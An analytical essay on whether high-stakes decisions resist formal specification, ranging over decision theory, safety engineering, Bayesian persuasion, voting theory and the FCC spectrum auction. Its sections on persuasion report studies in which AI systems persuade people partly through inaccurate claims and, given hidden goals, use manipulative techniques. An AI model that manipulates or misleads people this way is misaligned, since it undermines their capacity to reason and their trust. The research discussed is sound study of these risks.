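When a decision will change what a person wants, success is hard to specify because there is no fixed set of wishes to write down. The difficulty comes from the change in wishes, not from the stakes. *Changing one's mind* (Ben-Menahem, 2020) retells a case that Ullmann-Margalit discussed with the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, in which a person must open one of two identical doors, one of which hides a treasure. The stakes are as high as the treasure is valuable, yet the decision is trivial to formalize. Each door is equally likely to hide the treasure, so either choice is rational.

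Ullmann-Margalit also limited her account to private life, explicitly excluding decisions that people make in office and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Her account therefore doesn't directly support the claim about strategy and institutions. It might extend to some cases, such as a school system that shapes the values by which the next generation will judge it, but that would need a separate argument.

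Her further argument, that people cannot justify their most basic norms, is weaker. She reasoned that every justification starts from norms a person already holds, much as a mathematical proof starts from axioms. Ben-Menahem objects that people's beliefs don't form a deductive system. People can revise a basic norm when it leads to results they find unacceptable, as scientists revise a theory that keeps failing its tests. If so, a big decision can be reasonable even if nobody can turn the reasons for it into a specification.

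Ullmann-Margalit advises breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible steps where possible. A couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. Similarly, a government can try a policy in one region. The smaller step has lower stakes and produces evidence that makes the next step easier to specify, so in these cases lower stakes and greater formalizability do go together.

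But people can take small steps without noticing where they lead, which she calls drifting. She cites research suggesting that some people enter a life of crime this way, without ever deciding to. No single step has high stakes, although the whole series does. The stakes of each decision thus depend partly on how someone divides a course of action into decisions.

### Three earlier versions of the claim

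The best-known statement of the inverse relation comes from Donald Schön's *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (1983), which describes professional work as a landscape. Practitioners can use research-based techniques on the high ground, but the swamp below is full of confusing "messes" that no technique can resolve. Schön thought the problems of the high ground were often relatively unimportant to clients or society, and that "in the swamp are the problems of greatest human concern".

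Schön's main evidence is the history of formal modelling. Operations research, the use of mathematics to plan complex operations, grew out of submarine searches and bomb tracking in the Second World War. After the war, analysts applied computer models to everything from stock control to criminal justice, and by the late 1960s someone had modelled almost every problem. Schön reports that even modellers increasingly agreed that the early hopes were greatly inflated. The models had proved useful for stock control and logistics but had generally failed in business management, housing policy and criminal justice.

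This is evidence that formal methods did badly in complex and poorly defined fields. Schön doesn't measure how important those fields were, although few people would dispute that housing matters more than a warehouse's stock levels. His own history also includes a large exception, since mathematics helped solve the vital problem of finding enemy submarines. He attributes the failures partly to conflicting aims. This suggests that formal methods work where people agree on the aim, and people sometimes agree on very important aims, such as curing a disease.

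*A Framework for Management Information Systems* (Gorry and Scott Morton, 1971) sorts business decisions into a grid to help companies plan their computer systems. The columns come from the management scholar Robert Anthony. Operational control means carrying out specific tasks, management control means using resources well, and strategic planning means choosing an organisation's objectives and policies. The rows come from Herbert Simon. A decision is fully structured if there are rules for noticing the problem, devising solutions and choosing among them, and unstructured if there are rules for none of these. The table gives the paper's examples of structured and unstructured decisions, leaving out the semi-structured ones in between.

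| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Processing orders, restocking | Analysing budget variances, short-term forecasting | Mix of a tanker fleet, factory location |
| Unstructured | Project cost control, scheduling jobs on machines | Preparing budgets, planning sales and production | Mergers and acquisitions, new products |

If structure simply declined from left to right, the top right and bottom left cells would be nearly empty. Both contain examples, but Gorry and Morton chose them only to illustrate the cells, so the examples don't refute the claim. Gorry and Morton did believe in something like an inverse relation between stakes and structure. They wrote that senior managers deal with unstructured decisions, if not for most of their time, then "for most of their significant decisions", but they gave no count to support this.

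Gorry and Morton took their distinction between kinds of decisions from Simon, whose definition makes it harder to use as evidence that higher-stakes decisions are less formalizable. Simon had defined decisions without a set procedure as "novel, unstructured and consequential", and one of his explanations for the missing procedure was that the decision is important enough to deserve individual treatment. Important decisions are therefore less "programmed" partly by definition. Gorry and Morton preferred the words "structured" and "unstructured", which put more weight on the character of the problem.

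Where a decision belongs in the grid also depends on how much of it one includes. Gorry and Morton considered the location of a factory largely structured, since a model of the distribution system would probably settle it. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) use the same decision as their example of a one-off strategic choice, but they include geopolitics, taxes and the effect on the company's brand as well as logistics. They doubt that a company could leave all of it to an AI system.

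*An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* (1989) reports a laboratory study with business students that tested part of the grid. The results firmly supported the assumption that different types of system need different kinds of information. The experiment did not address whether important decisions have less structure.

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz wrote about science for public policy, especially on environmental risks. Their 1993 paper, *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, has a diagram with uncertainty on one axis and decision stakes on the other. When both are low, ordinary applied science is enough. Intermediate levels call for the kind of professional judgement that doctors and engineers use. When either is high, they recommend "post-normal" science, in which everyone with a stake in the issue helps to judge the quality of the evidence. They say that in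 the typical case, facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent.

Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram puts stakes and uncertainty on separate axes, which does not imply that the two are correlated. A decision can have high stakes and little uncertainty, and the word "either" covers that case. Funtowicz and Ravetz also define stakes unusually broadly, as "all the various costs, benefits, and value commitments" of the parties. A dispute about values can therefore raise the stakes by definition, and it also makes success harder to specify. Some of the apparent connection between high stakes and poor formalizability would follow from the definition alone. They support their case with examples and a general criticism of untestable computer models, and they call the diagram a heuristic tool, meaning an aid to thinking.

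All three versions are classifications or informed generalisations. To establish a correlation, someone would have to choose a set of decisions without regard to whether they fit the claim, rate the stakes and formalizability of each one separately, and count how many fall into each combination. A grid alone does not show those counts.

### Four possible causes

Even without a count, the inverse relation would be credible if high stakes came with features that make decisions hard to formalize. Four such features are plausible.

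Rarity is the most obvious reason that high-stakes decisions might be harder to formalize. A government makes few decisions that affect the whole country, so it gains little experience with any one kind and has little chance to reuse a specification. Ullmann-Margalit made the same point about private life, where people have little past experience to draw on for a big decision. But in a note to the 2006 essay, she observed that marrying is rare for each person but common in society. Similarly, a decision that is new to one mayor may be familiar to many others. Rarity also matters less where knowledge comes from physics, since engineers can calculate how a bridge will behave in a flood that no one living has seen.

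A longer delay *t* before anyone can recognise and correct a mistake raises the stakes, because it increases the loss, *d* × *t* + *r*. It also makes inference harder, because the evidence arrives too late to guide the decision or the next few like it. An agency's charter has both problems if its faults take twenty years to appear. Long delays could therefore produce a real inverse relation between stakes and formalizability without either causing the other.

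The more people a decision affects, the more likely they are to disagree about its ends. Suppose, for illustration, that each group has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposed definition of success, independently of the others. The chance that every group accepts it is 81 percent with two groups, but only 35 percent with ten. Schön explains the limits of technique in a similar way. He argues that while the ends conflict, there is as yet no "problem" to solve, and people first have to settle what they are trying to do. In his example, planners who have decided which road to build can use engineering to build it well, but the question may reopen when the road turns out to destroy a neighbourhood. Large groups can still agree on an end, as when hundreds of passengers all want their plane to avoid other planes.

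High-stakes decisions can be harder to formalize because other people react to them. A shop that lowers one price by a cent will probably get no response from its competitors, but if it halves all its prices, they will have to respond. The shop then has to predict both their response and what they expect it to do next. But people also react to one another in a card game played for matchsticks, where little is at stake and the rules are completely formal. Reactions make formalization difficult mainly when nobody can list the other side's possible moves.

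A decision can have high stakes without involving delay, contested ends or reactions from other people, and then there is no reason to expect it to resist formalization. These features are more closely associated with leverage. A high-leverage decision takes effect through many later decisions, which other people make over many years and for their own purposes, so all three features are likely. The claim that higher-stakes decisions are harder to formalize would be more plausible if it were about leverage.

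### High-stakes decisions that engineers have formalized

Safety engineering provides the clearest cases of high stakes without those features. When two airliners are on course to collide, hundreds of lives depend on what the pilots do in the next half minute. The collision avoidance system in each aircraft estimates the time left by dividing the distance by the speed of approach. Two aircraft that are 10 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres a second have

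10,000 / 400 = 25 seconds.

If two aircraft are too close in height and the time until their closest approach falls below a set threshold, their collision-avoidance systems tell the pilots to climb or descend. The two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. Only a few variables are needed to describe the situation, and both crews want to keep a minimum distance.

Railway signalling has an equally precise rule. Roughly, a signal may let a train through only if the track ahead is empty, the points are locked in position, and no conflicting route is open. Many railways detect trains by running an electric current through the rails, which a train's wheels divert. A power failure has the same effect on the equipment as a train, so the system treats the track as occupied and keeps the signal at red. This is a sound overapproximation in hardware. It sometimes counts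 trains that aren't there and delays real ones unnecessarily, but a dead circuit doesn't let a second train onto occupied track.

A nuclear reactor's protection system compares quantities such as pressure, temperature and power with fixed limits. It may, for example, shut down the chain reaction when two of four sensors show a value beyond the limit. This way, one faulty sensor doesn't cause a shutdown by itself, and the system can still act if some sensors stop working.

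Formalization is less complete in chemical plants, where one error can spread through the whole system. Marx and colleagues remark in passing, without giving figures, that high-stakes actions in these plants generally follow standard procedures and undergo additional controls. But a written procedure is not necessarily a specification. A program can confirm that an operator closed one valve before opening another, but not that the operator stopped when something smelled wrong. The experienced workers in Shaw's account used to notice trouble by smell.

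In these cases, the high stakes were a reason to formalize. A specification that takes a team of engineers years to write is worth the effort if it prevents one crash, but hardly anyone would spend that long on a rule for choosing a birthday present. High stakes can therefore increase formalizability, while rarity, delay, contested ends and reactions reduce it. The net effect could differ between fields.

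The engineers also had advantages that a government deciding whether to close its border lacks. They could usually rely on a safe action, such as stopping the train or shutting down the reactor, though a reactor still needs cooling long after shutdown. Closing a border and leaving it open can both lead to many deaths, so neither is a safe default. A train also does not change its behaviour to get around a signalling rule, as a smuggler might to get around a border closure.

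A defender of the inverse relation can answer that engineers have formalized only part of each decision. Designing a reactor's protection system does not settle whether the country should have nuclear power, where to put the plant or how long to keep the waste. Those decisions have more leverage, and people have argued about them for decades. This answer is fair, but it supports a claim about leverage better than one about stakes, and even the claim about leverage has exceptions. For example, a railway signalling rule affects every later train movement on the line, yet engineers can prove, within a model of the track, that it prevents collisions.

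The examples of floodgates, trains and reactors show that certification covers some decisions on which hundreds or thousands of lives depend, so it is too strong to conclude that it covers mainly the work that matters "least". Certification may still miss most high-leverage decisions, but that depends on the first two premises, and these examples don't settle it.

### How routine decisions disappear from the count

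The inverse relation can also look stronger than it is because people stop noticing decisions once a procedure handles them. Gorry and Morton describe how this happened with restocking. A well-paid middle manager used to decide when to reorder goods and how many, and the quality of those decisions could greatly affect profits. By 1971 companies were restocking standard items with a formula that, on average, did better than most people.

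In its textbook form, the formula balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of storage. Let *D* be the number of units the company uses in a year, *K* the fixed cost of an order, and *h* the cost of storing one unit for a year. If the company orders *Q* units at a time, it places *D*/*Q* orders and has *Q*/2 units in stock on average. Its yearly cost is

*K* × *D*/*Q* + *h* × *Q*/2,

which is lowest when *Q* = √(2*KD*/*h*). With 1,000 units a year, 20 per order and 4 for storage, the best order is √10,000 = 100 units. The restocking decision still affects profits, but a manager asked to name the company's important decisions would probably no longer mention it. Gorry and Morton expected the boundary between structured and unstructured decisions to keep moving in this way, with ten new problems for every one that managers solved.

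A second invented example shows what this does to a correlation. Take 100 decisions, 25 in each of four groups: high-stakes and formalizable, high-stakes and not formalizable, low-stakes and formalizable, and low-stakes and not formalizable. Half of the decisions are formalizable at either level of stakes, so the correlation is zero. Now suppose that 20 of the high-stakes formalizable decisions have become so routine that nobody lists them. For a table with two rows and two columns, the correlation is

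φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of high-stakes decisions that are and are not formalizable, and *c* and *d* are the same for low stakes. With *a* = 5 and the other three equal to 25,

φ = (5 × 25 − 25 × 25) / √(30 × 50 × 30 × 50) = −500 / 1,500 ≈ −0.33.

Among the 80 decisions left on the list, only 17 percent of those with high stakes are formalizable, compared with 50 percent of those with low stakes. An observer would find a clear inverse relation between stakes and formalizability, although the full set had none.

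People are also likely to forget decisions with low stakes that nobody could formalize, such as how to word a birthday card or which story to tell at dinner. If 20 of these disappear from the list as well, the correlation becomes

(5 × 5 − 25 × 25) / √(30 × 30 × 30 × 30) = −600 / 900 ≈ −0.67.

The numbers are arbitrary, and the real relation between stakes and formalizability may well be negative even when every decision is included. But the example shows why a list of decisions recalled from memory is poor evidence, whether it comes from an experienced manager or a philosopher choosing examples.

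Laboratory experiments on decision-making are not much help either. In the Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions*, the researcher Hechtlinger says that they often rely on highly simplified tasks, which are very different from the consequential decisions people face in real life. A better test could start from records, such as those of every decision that several hospitals or ministries made in a year. One group of raters would estimate the stakes and another the formalizability, without seeing each other's ratings. Researchers would have to include decisions that software already makes, and report the results both per decision and by total stakes, since the braking example shows that the two can differ.

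## Strategy, persuasion and the design of institutions

The second premise claims that strategy, persuasion and the design of institutions resist specification. This could be true even if high stakes do not generally make decisions harder to formalize. All three subjects have a formal theory: game theory for strategy, the economics of information for persuasion, and mechanism design for institutions. Whether the premise holds depends on how much these theories leave for people to supply.

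### Strategy and game theory

A strategy has large effects because it guides many later decisions. A government that chooses to contain a rival rather than trade with it influences its budgets, alliances and weapons programmes for decades, and most of the officials who carry out the policy had no part in choosing it.

Game theory describes a strategic situation by listing the players, the actions each can take, what each player knows, and how much each values every outcome. Its best-known solution is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. If the game is small and the lists are complete, a program can easily check whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium.

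An invented crisis shows what the lists leave out. A government can demand a disputed island or leave the matter alone. If the rival backs down, the government gains the island, which it values at 100. If the rival fights, the war costs the government 300. Let *q* be the probability that the rival backs down. The demand is then worth

100*q* − 300(1 − *q*) = 400*q* − 300,

which is positive only if *q* is above 0.75. The calculation is trivial, but the rival has every reason to hide its true willingness to fight, so *q* is hard to estimate. Ministers may disagree about the 300, and nobody may have thought of a third option, such as governing the island jointly. A certificate could show only that the demand was the better of two options, given two disputed numbers.

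### Evaluating AI for foreign policy

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) argues that research on AI governance should make foreign policy a priority. It defines foreign policy as how political actors formulate and implement external objectives, including through negotiations, sanctions, crisis response and the use of force. Mistakes can be catastrophic and irreversible, and they often harm foreigners who cannot vote the government out. Governments also cannot try out a system during a crisis and improve it afterwards, as a company might with a new product.

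Pozniak and Sania group the difficulties under representation, inference and specification, the three requirements for formalizing any decision about the world. They illustrate the problem of representation with the board game Diplomacy. The game has fixed rules, but real negotiators can dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules, and they can combine proposals, legal instruments and tactics in an enormous number of ways. A multiple-choice test of diplomacy therefore reveals little about diplomatic judgement as a whole, though it may be useful for a narrow task.

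Inference is difficult because governments keep some preferences private and deliberately misrepresent others, and because nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Success is hard to specify because a government may want security, legitimacy, economic advantage and its own political survival at once, and may also need its parliament to ratify the result. Pozniak and Sania call defining success "partly a political act", and they want evaluations to reward AI systems that point out trade-offs instead of forcing a single answer.

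To see how much research addresses these problems, the researchers merged three overlapping collections of papers and screened 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026. A keyword search of titles and abstracts produced 870 candidates, and they added a sample of 500 records that the search had rejected. A language model labelled all 1,370, and the researchers checked the most relevant ones by hand. The model accepted 413 as relevant, but 310 of these concerned cyber or information operations and 85 concerned general negotiation. Only 12 papers, or 0.015 percent of the records, evaluated AI for statecraft itself. Five dealt with real-world statecraft, for example testing whether language models escalate military crises. The other seven used strategy games, six of them Diplomacy.

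The public literature is probably small, but it may well contain more than 12 papers. The keyword search found all 17 papers that Pozniak and Sania used as a test, and none of the 500 rejected records in the sample should have been included. But even if the sample was random, finding no misses in 500 is compatible with a miss rate of about 3 in 500, which would mean more than 450 missed papers among some 79,000 rejected records. Pozniak and Sania also acknowledge that governments may hold classified evaluations and that titles and abstracts don't show everything.

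Strategy may be possible to specify even if no evaluations of it exist. For example, "The ceasefire lasts twelve months, with no more than five violations confirmed by the monitors" is a precise condition, but nobody can know in advance whether an AI's negotiating plan will meet it, because that depends on what two armies later choose to do. Disagreement about aims is a more direct obstacle to specification. If one side uses the twelve months to rearm, the ceasefire still meets the condition, but the government that negotiated it may consider it a failure.

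### Dividing strategy into smaller tasks

Pozniak and Sania want researchers to start from the work that foreign ministries do and divide it into bounded tasks, rather than score AI systems on foreign policy as a whole. People would then recombine the results, with responsibility returning to an accountable official at each point. A "task card" would describe each task. Researchers would also specify the official's role and a scoring method, separating what they can score directly from what experts must judge and what the test should leave unresolved. Where possible, they would compare officials working alone, AI working alone, and the two together.

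The table lists their five example tasks with some of the criteria they suggest. For each task, the last column adds a condition that a program could plausibly check.

| Task | Criteria suggested by Pozniak and Sania | A condition that a program could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping actors and their constraints | Coverage, sources, marked uncertainty | Every claim about an actor has a link to a source |
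| Detecting signs of escalation | Calibration, false alarms, resistance to deception | Every warning has a probability and a link to evidence |
| Generating policy options | Trade-offs, legal feasibility, peaceful alternatives | No option exceeds a stated spending limit |
| Reviewing draft language | Accurate citation, ambiguity, obligations | Every cross-reference leads to an existing clause |
| Tracking compliance with an agreement | Sources, consistency over time, conflicting evidence | No declared number of weapons exceeds the agreed ceiling |

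These conditions are useful because a faulty cross-reference in a treaty can cause a dispute, but they don't help a government decide whether to sign the treaty.

Recombining the tasks can also introduce errors that tests of each task would miss. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes how every contributor can do competent work and the final commitment can still be unjustified, because assumptions and doubts get lost on the way. He calls this loss qualification attrition. In the island crisis, suppose an analyst reports a 90 percent chance that the rival will back down if its ally stays neutral. If the ally joins in, the chance is only 20 percent, and neutrality is as likely as not. The overall chance is

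0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55,

so the demand is worth 400 × 0.55 − 300 = −80. If the briefing that reaches the minister contains only the 90 percent, the demand appears to be worth +60.

Hill's argument is theoretical, and he doesn't measure how often this happens. A program could reduce the danger by rejecting any briefing that omits an assumption the analyst had marked as important, but it could not detect the omission of an assumption that nobody had marked. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes a related check for company boards approving an AI strategy. An independent team would grade the evidence for each assumption behind the strategy, from "documented" to "contradicted". Janssen says nobody has yet validated the method. Even if it works, the board would still have to choose the strategy.

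### An exact solution to the persuader's problem

Persuasion has leverage because it changes the decisions of others, including voters, legislators and the people who oversee AI systems. Its formal theory is more complete than the theory of strategy in one respect. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows exactly how a persuader should choose what information to produce for a rational listener.

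In their main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. She considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor and judge initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result honestly.

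Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 percent of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that is deliberately imprecise. It always incriminates a guilty defendant, and it also incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 70 × 3/7 = 30 innocent ones. For an incriminated defendant, the judge calculates

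P(guilty | incriminated) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

and convicts. The conviction rate is 60 percent, although she knows that only 30 percent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The judge ends up exactly undecided because the prosecutor incriminates as many innocent people as possible while still getting her to convict. If she were 55 percent sure of guilt, the prosecutor could incriminate a few more and she would still convict. The model assumes that she convicts when undecided.

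Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method uses a function *v*(*μ*), the prosecutor's payoff when the judge believes in guilt with probability *μ*. In this example, the payoff is 0 when *μ* is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise. An investigation can produce any distribution of beliefs in the judge whose average equals the prior, 0.3. The prosecutor's highest possible average payoff is the value at the prior of the lowest concave curve that never falls below *v*. Here that curve equals 2*μ* up to *μ* = 0.5 and 1 above it, so its value at 0.3 is 0.6.

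This analysis doesn't settle whether the prosecutor manipulated the judge. The judge heard no lies, knew the prosecutor's motive and reasoned correctly from the evidence. But her verdict was right in only 70 of 100 cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without a hearing, and she convicted 30 innocent people. Some would call this manipulation because the prosecutor deliberately avoided evidence that would have cleared them, while others would call it legitimate advocacy under rules that everyone knew. The model represents beliefs, actions and payoffs, but not the difference between these two views.

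The exact solution also requires a great deal of knowledge. Kamenica (2019) explains that the theory concerns people who understand how the information is generated and respond to it rationally. The economist Matthew Robertson changed the example by giving the judge an extra loss, *λ*, for convicting an innocent person. If a correct verdict is worth *Π* to her, she convicts only when her probability of guilt is at least

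(*Π* + *λ*) / (2*Π* + *λ*).

With *Π* = 1 and *λ* = 2, the threshold is 0.75, and the highest possible conviction rate falls to 0.3 / 0.75 = 40 percent. A prosecutor who doesn't know about the loss and uses the original investigation gets no convictions, because the judge never becomes more than 50 percent sure. Outside such examples, even listing the possible states of the world is difficult. A participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, an online discussion of using the model for persuasive AI, expected this to be practically impossible in most cases.

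### AI against expert persuaders

A persuader who can measure success doesn't need a model of the listener. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

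The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second round after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control, and how much further AI moved them.

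| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in percentage points | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 survey workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

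In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to a professional canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Participants had also volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to strangers by text. People who would never join such a study might react differently, and friends, or politicians speaking in person, might do better against AI.

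The experiments nevertheless show that persuasiveness can be defined precisely enough to measure and optimise. The score does not distinguish a change of mind based on good evidence from one based on an invented statistic. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of factual claims per conversation explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

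A safety specification could address part of this problem, for instance by requiring every factual claim to have a source in an approved database. An AI could still mislead people by selecting which true claims to present, and ruling that out would require a definition of manipulation.

### Attempts to define manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four concepts used in definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Researchers have tried to make each one precise.

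An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can represent this with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions, features of the world and the reward. The system has an incentive to change a person's beliefs if a path of arrows leads from a decision through those beliefs to the reward. In a video service, for example, a path might lead from the recommended video through the viewer's tastes to the time spent watching. Such an incentive isn't always objectionable, since a program that chooses maths exercises also has an incentive to change what its pupils believe. Looking only at the reward can also miss manipulative habits that a language model has learned by imitating its training data.

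Definitions of intent are meant to exclude accidents. Under one proposal, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and expected no alternative to serve its goals better. To check this, researchers need to know the system's goals and beliefs. In a language model, both are usually implicit in billions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

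Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. By that standard, the prosecutor did not manipulate the judge, who knew everything about the investigation. But almost everyone is unaware of something about how a chatbot works, and Carroll and colleagues find it unclear which kinds of ignorance should count. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for defining the law's terms, calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but says that relying on it sometimes backfires. A shopper may know that a countdown timer on a website is a sales trick and still feel hurried by it.

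Under a simple formal definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires estimating what would otherwise have happened. Comparing people's views with their earlier ones doesn't work, because views also change for good reasons, such as reading the news. Some researchers instead compare the change with the "natural" change that would have occurred without the system. But if people would have become more polarised anyway, that is an odd standard. In politics, deciding which changes of opinion are harmful usually means taking a side.

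A definition that required all four elements would no longer cover the maths program, which does no harm, but it would be even harder to apply because a checker would need evidence of every element.

Truthfulness is not enough either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by telling them about real, recent plane crashes.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tried to measure manipulation directly. They define it as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. They distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever someone is manipulated, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change to their detriment. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions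 about public policy, finance or health. Two groups talked to an AI with a hidden goal, which was instructed to use manipulative techniques in one group and not to deceive in the other. A control group read information cards.

How often the AI used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) similarly found, in 1,035 conversations, that existing methods could identify manipulative tactics, but that these tactics did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

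These results are consistent with the definition. Clumsy manipulation often fails and honest arguments often succeed, so manipulation need not correlate closely with changes in belief. But the results show that neither obvious approach is enough to guarantee that an AI won't manipulate people. A rule against listed tactics would allow an AI to change minds by other improper means, and a limit on how much beliefs may change would also restrict good teachers.

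### A theorem about voting rules

Institutions are influential because their rules apply to decisions their designers will never see. A country may use the same voting rule for a century. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, starts with a desired result and looks for rules that produce it even when everyone acts in their own interest.

One of its most famous results, on the limits of voting, was proved independently in the 1970s by the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite. It applies to any rule that picks one winner from the voters' rankings without using chance, and under which at least three options can win. If no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favorite among the options that can win.

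Under the ordinary voting rule, the option with the most first places wins. This rule is not a dictatorship, so voters must sometimes be able to gain by voting insincerely. Suppose four voters prefer A, three prefer B, and two rank C first, B second and A last. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins with four votes. If C's two supporters vote for B instead, B wins with five, an outcome they prefer to A.

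The theorem guides designers by showing that they must give up at least one of its conditions. Some designers restrict the preferences people can have. If three council members want speed limits of 30, 40 and 60, and everyone prefers limits closer to their own ideal, the council can choose the middle value, 40. The member who wants 30 gains nothing by asking for 10, because the middle value would still be 40. Other designers use payments. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a bidder can do no better than bid what the item is worth to them.

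Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to every voting rule of a certain type, including rules nobody has invented yet. Few people who believed that institutional design resists formalization would have expected such a result. But the theorem does not settle whether a country should tolerate insincere voting, as most democracies do, or offer only two options.

### The broadcast incentive auction

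The best counterexample to the second premise is probably the auction that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held in 2016 and 2017 to move radio frequencies from television to mobile internet. It raised $19.8 billion, according to *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking* (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017). Of that, $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters that gave up their licences, and the government kept more than $7 billion after costs.

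Private trades would probably not have achieved this. Mobile internet companies need large, continuous blocks of frequencies, so one broadcaster in the middle of a block could have demanded an exorbitant price. Congress solved this in 2012 by guaranteeing every broadcaster interference-free coverage on some channel, but not necessarily its current one. The FCC could then move a station that refused to sell.

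In the part of the auction that bought licences, the FCC offered each station a high price and lowered it step by step. Before each reduction, a program checked whether the station could still fit on the remaining channels alongside the stations that had declined to sell. If it could, the station received a lower offer and could accept it or leave the auction; otherwise, its price stayed the same. The owner of a single station could therefore do no better than to accept offers above what the licence was worth to them and refuse the rest. An owner of several stations might still gain by keeping one out of the auction to raise the price of the others.

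The program had to solve a precisely defined problem. It had to assign each station *s* a channel *γ*(*s*) from the station's list of permitted channels, without giving any two stations a combination of channels that the FCC had forbidden because of interference. For example, if three stations interfere with one another on the same channel and only two channels are left, they cannot all stay on air. The full problem covered 2,990 stations in the United States and Canada and more than 2.5 million interference constraints. *The Broadcaster-Repacking Problem* (2016) lists the same permitted channels and interference constraints, plus a rule that no station may occupy more than one channel.

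As with proofs, checking a proposed assignment is much easier than finding one. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Newman and colleagues' solver solved 96 percent of 10,000 difficult test cases within a minute, compared with 80 percent for the best standard solver. If it ran out of time, the auction treated the station as impossible to fit and froze its price. This rule was conservative, as a sound overapproximation is. It could make the government pay too much, but it could not leave a station without a channel.

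The solver's speed also influenced the rules. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that the FCC would have had to choose a different kind of auction if such advanced techniques had not been available. In Newman and colleagues' national simulations, replacing the solver with a simple one made the purchases 3.55 times as expensive, an increase of about $5.1 billion.

There was no proof that the auction's result was the best possible. In simulations of the area around New York, the auction lost about 5 percent more broadcasting value than the ideal allocation. Newman and colleagues could not compute the ideal allocation for the whole country, even with several days of computing time.

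The interference part of the problem is the same whatever auction rules the government chooses. Kearns and Dworkin (2014), in *A Computational Study of Feasible Repackings in the FCC Incentive Auctions*, studied this part separately, including how much spectrum the government could clear nationwide under any auction. They also had to make assumptions about how many broadcasters would take part, which they could not work out from physics.

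People negotiated the rest. Congress decided that more frequencies should go to mobile internet, that sales should be voluntary and that broadcasters staying on air deserved protection. It also decided who was eligible, and most low-power stations could neither sell their licences in the auction nor count on a new channel. Some of their owners challenged the rules in court and lost. Even the interference constraints depended on a judgement about how much interference is harmful. Engineers could have specified different choices just as precisely, but Congress could not have used the mathematics to determine which specification was fair.

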